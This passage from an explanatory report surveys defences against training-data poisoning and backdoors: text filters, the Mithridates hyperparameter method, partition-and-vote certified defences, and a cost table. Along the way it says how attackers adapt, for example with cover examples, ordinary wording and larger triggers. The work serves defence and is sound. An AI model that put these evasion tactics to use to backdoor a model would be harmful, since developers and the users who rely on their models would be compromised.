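The other attack fine-tunes the model on short answers written by a model instructed to love the target, with every explicit reference to the target removed. All 10,000 examples were poisoned, but the filters caught between 2% and 16% of them, and removing examples at random would have caught 10%. Filtering didn't weaken this attack. It seemed to weaken the attack through rewards, but removing a random 10% of the prompts had a similar effect on the UK versions, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

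They also tested the filters on a clean dataset of harmful requests, like those developers use to teach a model to refuse. They had set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean data, but it flagged 77.6% of this dataset because the requests contain words that are rare in the reference data. The semantic filter flagged 13.6%. A false-alarm rate measured on one dataset can be badly wrong for another, so a developer has to measure it on clean data similar to the data being filtered, and such clean data may not exist.

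We can't directly predict from these results how well the filters would work against a backdoor. Between a quarter and all of the data was poisoned in these experiments, whereas a backdoor might need only 250 documents. However, a repeated trigger phrase would be easier to find than a general preference for turkeys, unless the attacker used gradient matching to keep the trigger out of the data.

### Choosing settings that make poison less effective

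A developer can also make the model harder to poison without finding any poisoned examples. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) does this by adjusting hyperparameters, the training settings such as learning rate and batch size that developers already tune for accuracy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first measure how much poison a pipeline tolerates. The developer plants a simple test backdoor in copies of the dataset at increasing poisoning rates, trains a model on each copy, and finds the rate at which the backdoor reaches about half of its maximum success. They call this rate the resistance point.

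The test trigger is a pattern covering 5% of the picture, which makes it very easy to learn. A real attacker would have little reason to use one so large, because adversarial patches covering 2% to 10% of a picture can fool an unpoisoned model. A realistic backdoor should therefore need more poison than the test one, so the resistance point is a rough lower limit on the amount an attacker would need. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three pictures out of 50,000.

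The developer then poisons the dataset at twice that rate and searches for settings that keep accuracy high while preventing the model from learning the test backdoor. Finally, they measure the resistance point again with the new settings. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Dataset | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Gain | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
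|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% (3 examples) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 2.5 times | 3.3 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 3.4 times | 2.2 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 3.9 times | 1.4 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 3.9 times | 1.3 |

The new settings also helped against more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, where they raised the amount of poison needed by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 across the four attacks tested. The amount rose from 0.194% to 0.588% for a single-pixel trigger and from 0.018% to 0.066% for Narcissus.

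The new settings alone won't stop an attacker who can add hundreds of pictures, because the test backdoor still needs only 16. They are more useful with a limit on how much each person can contribute. If each account can add only one picture, an attacker needs 16 accounts instead of three to plant the test backdoor.

Larger gains in resistance soon require too great a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4. Accuracy on rare classes can also fall, because a model that fails to learn from small groups of poisoned examples also fails to learn from small groups of legitimate ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the "cat" class to 500 pictures, the resistant settings made the model less accurate on cats.

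The search for resistant settings trained 360 models, in addition to 99 for the ordinary search. At 8 to 10 minutes per CIFAR-10 model, the extra 360 take between 48 and 60 GPU-hours. That many pretraining runs would be infeasible for a large language model. Fine-tuning is more realistic, since 360 runs of three minutes each, as in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, would take 18 hours. *Mithridates* covers only classifiers, so a developer would have to test whether the gain in resistance extends to language models. Encouragingly, lowering the learning rate also raised the number of poisoned examples needed in Davies and Gal's fine-tuning tests.

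An attacker who knows about the new settings can supply more poison or use a larger trigger, though a larger trigger is easier to notice. The method doesn't cover attackers who use advance knowledge of the model to design their poison, or who tamper with the training code.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified defences come with a proof that a limited amount of poison can't change a particular answer, whatever the poison looks like. One method, deep partition aggregation, divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and returns their most common answer. A hash of each example's content determines its group, so an added example can affect only one model's answer.

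Suppose 11 models classify a traffic sign, and eight vote "stop" while three vote "speed limit". The table shows the worst an attacker could do by poisoning some of the groups.

| Groups poisoned | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

Poisoning a group can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is safe as long as the number of poisoned groups is less than half the original gap. Here the gap is five, so two added examples can't change the answer, but three might. Altering an existing example changes its hash and may move it to another group, so one alteration can affect two votes.

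The guarantee also holds for an input that carries a trigger. The answer will be the same as it would have been without the poison, though it may still be wrong. The guarantee fails if all the models share something the attacker has tampered with, such as an augmentation library or a pretrained model.

Protecting an answer against 250 added examples takes at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them must agree. On CIFAR-10, each model would have only about 100 training pictures, so many models would be wrong and they would rarely all agree. Training them doesn't necessarily take more computation than training one model on all the data, since each is trained on only a small part of it. But the developer has to store all 501 and run them on every input.

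If a developer split the training text of Davies and Gal's largest model into 501 parts and trained a separate model on each, every model would get about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of the original size.

Other certified defences add random noise to the data and train many models on the noisy versions. One of these, RAB, needs 1,000 models, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. If each took as long to train as their own CIFAR-10 models, RAB would take between 133 and 167 GPU-hours. They note that such methods certify a model only against triggers of one to four pixels, and reduce accuracy about as much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own strictest settings do.

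### What each defence costs both sides

If a filter catches a share d of the poisoned examples, an attacker must supply 1/(1 − d) times as many to get the same number through. That is 20 times as many for a filter that catches 95%, about 3 times as many for one that catches 68%, and only about 2% more for one that catches 2%. These figures assume that the filter catches the same share when there is more poison, though a larger batch may be easier to spot.

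| Defence | Cost to the defender | What it adds to the attacker's cost | How an attacker can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filtering | One extra training run; about 7% of clean data in the example above | Extra examples to disguise the poison | Add cover examples with true labels |
| Telltale | One extra training run with all losses recorded; 0.2–2% of clean data on CIFAR-10 | About 20 times as many examples at 95% detection | Choose examples whose losses behave normally |
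| Filters for text | One or more passes over the data; an unpredictable share of clean data | Between almost nothing and 3 times as many examples | Choose common subjects and ordinary wording |
| *Mithridates* | 360 extra models; 1.3–3.3 percentage points of accuracy | 2.5–5.3 times as many examples | Supply more poison or use a larger trigger |
| Partition and vote | Hundreds of small models, all run on every input | Enough examples to overturn the vote | Supply more poison; disguising it doesn't help |

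Disguising poison can also make it less effective. In Gao and colleagues' test of Adap-Blend, the attacker added as many cover examples as poisoned ones, and the backdoor worked on only 73.8% of triggered pictures, compared with 99.4% for the *BadNets* patch.

A developer can combine a filter with training settings that resist poison. On CIFAR-10, the test backdoor in *Mithridates* needed three poisoned pictures with ordinary settings and 16 with resistant ones. If a filter also caught 95% of the poison, the attacker would have to supply about 320 pictures for 16 to get through. This calculation assumes that the two defences don't interfere with each other. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left combining their method with other defences to future work.
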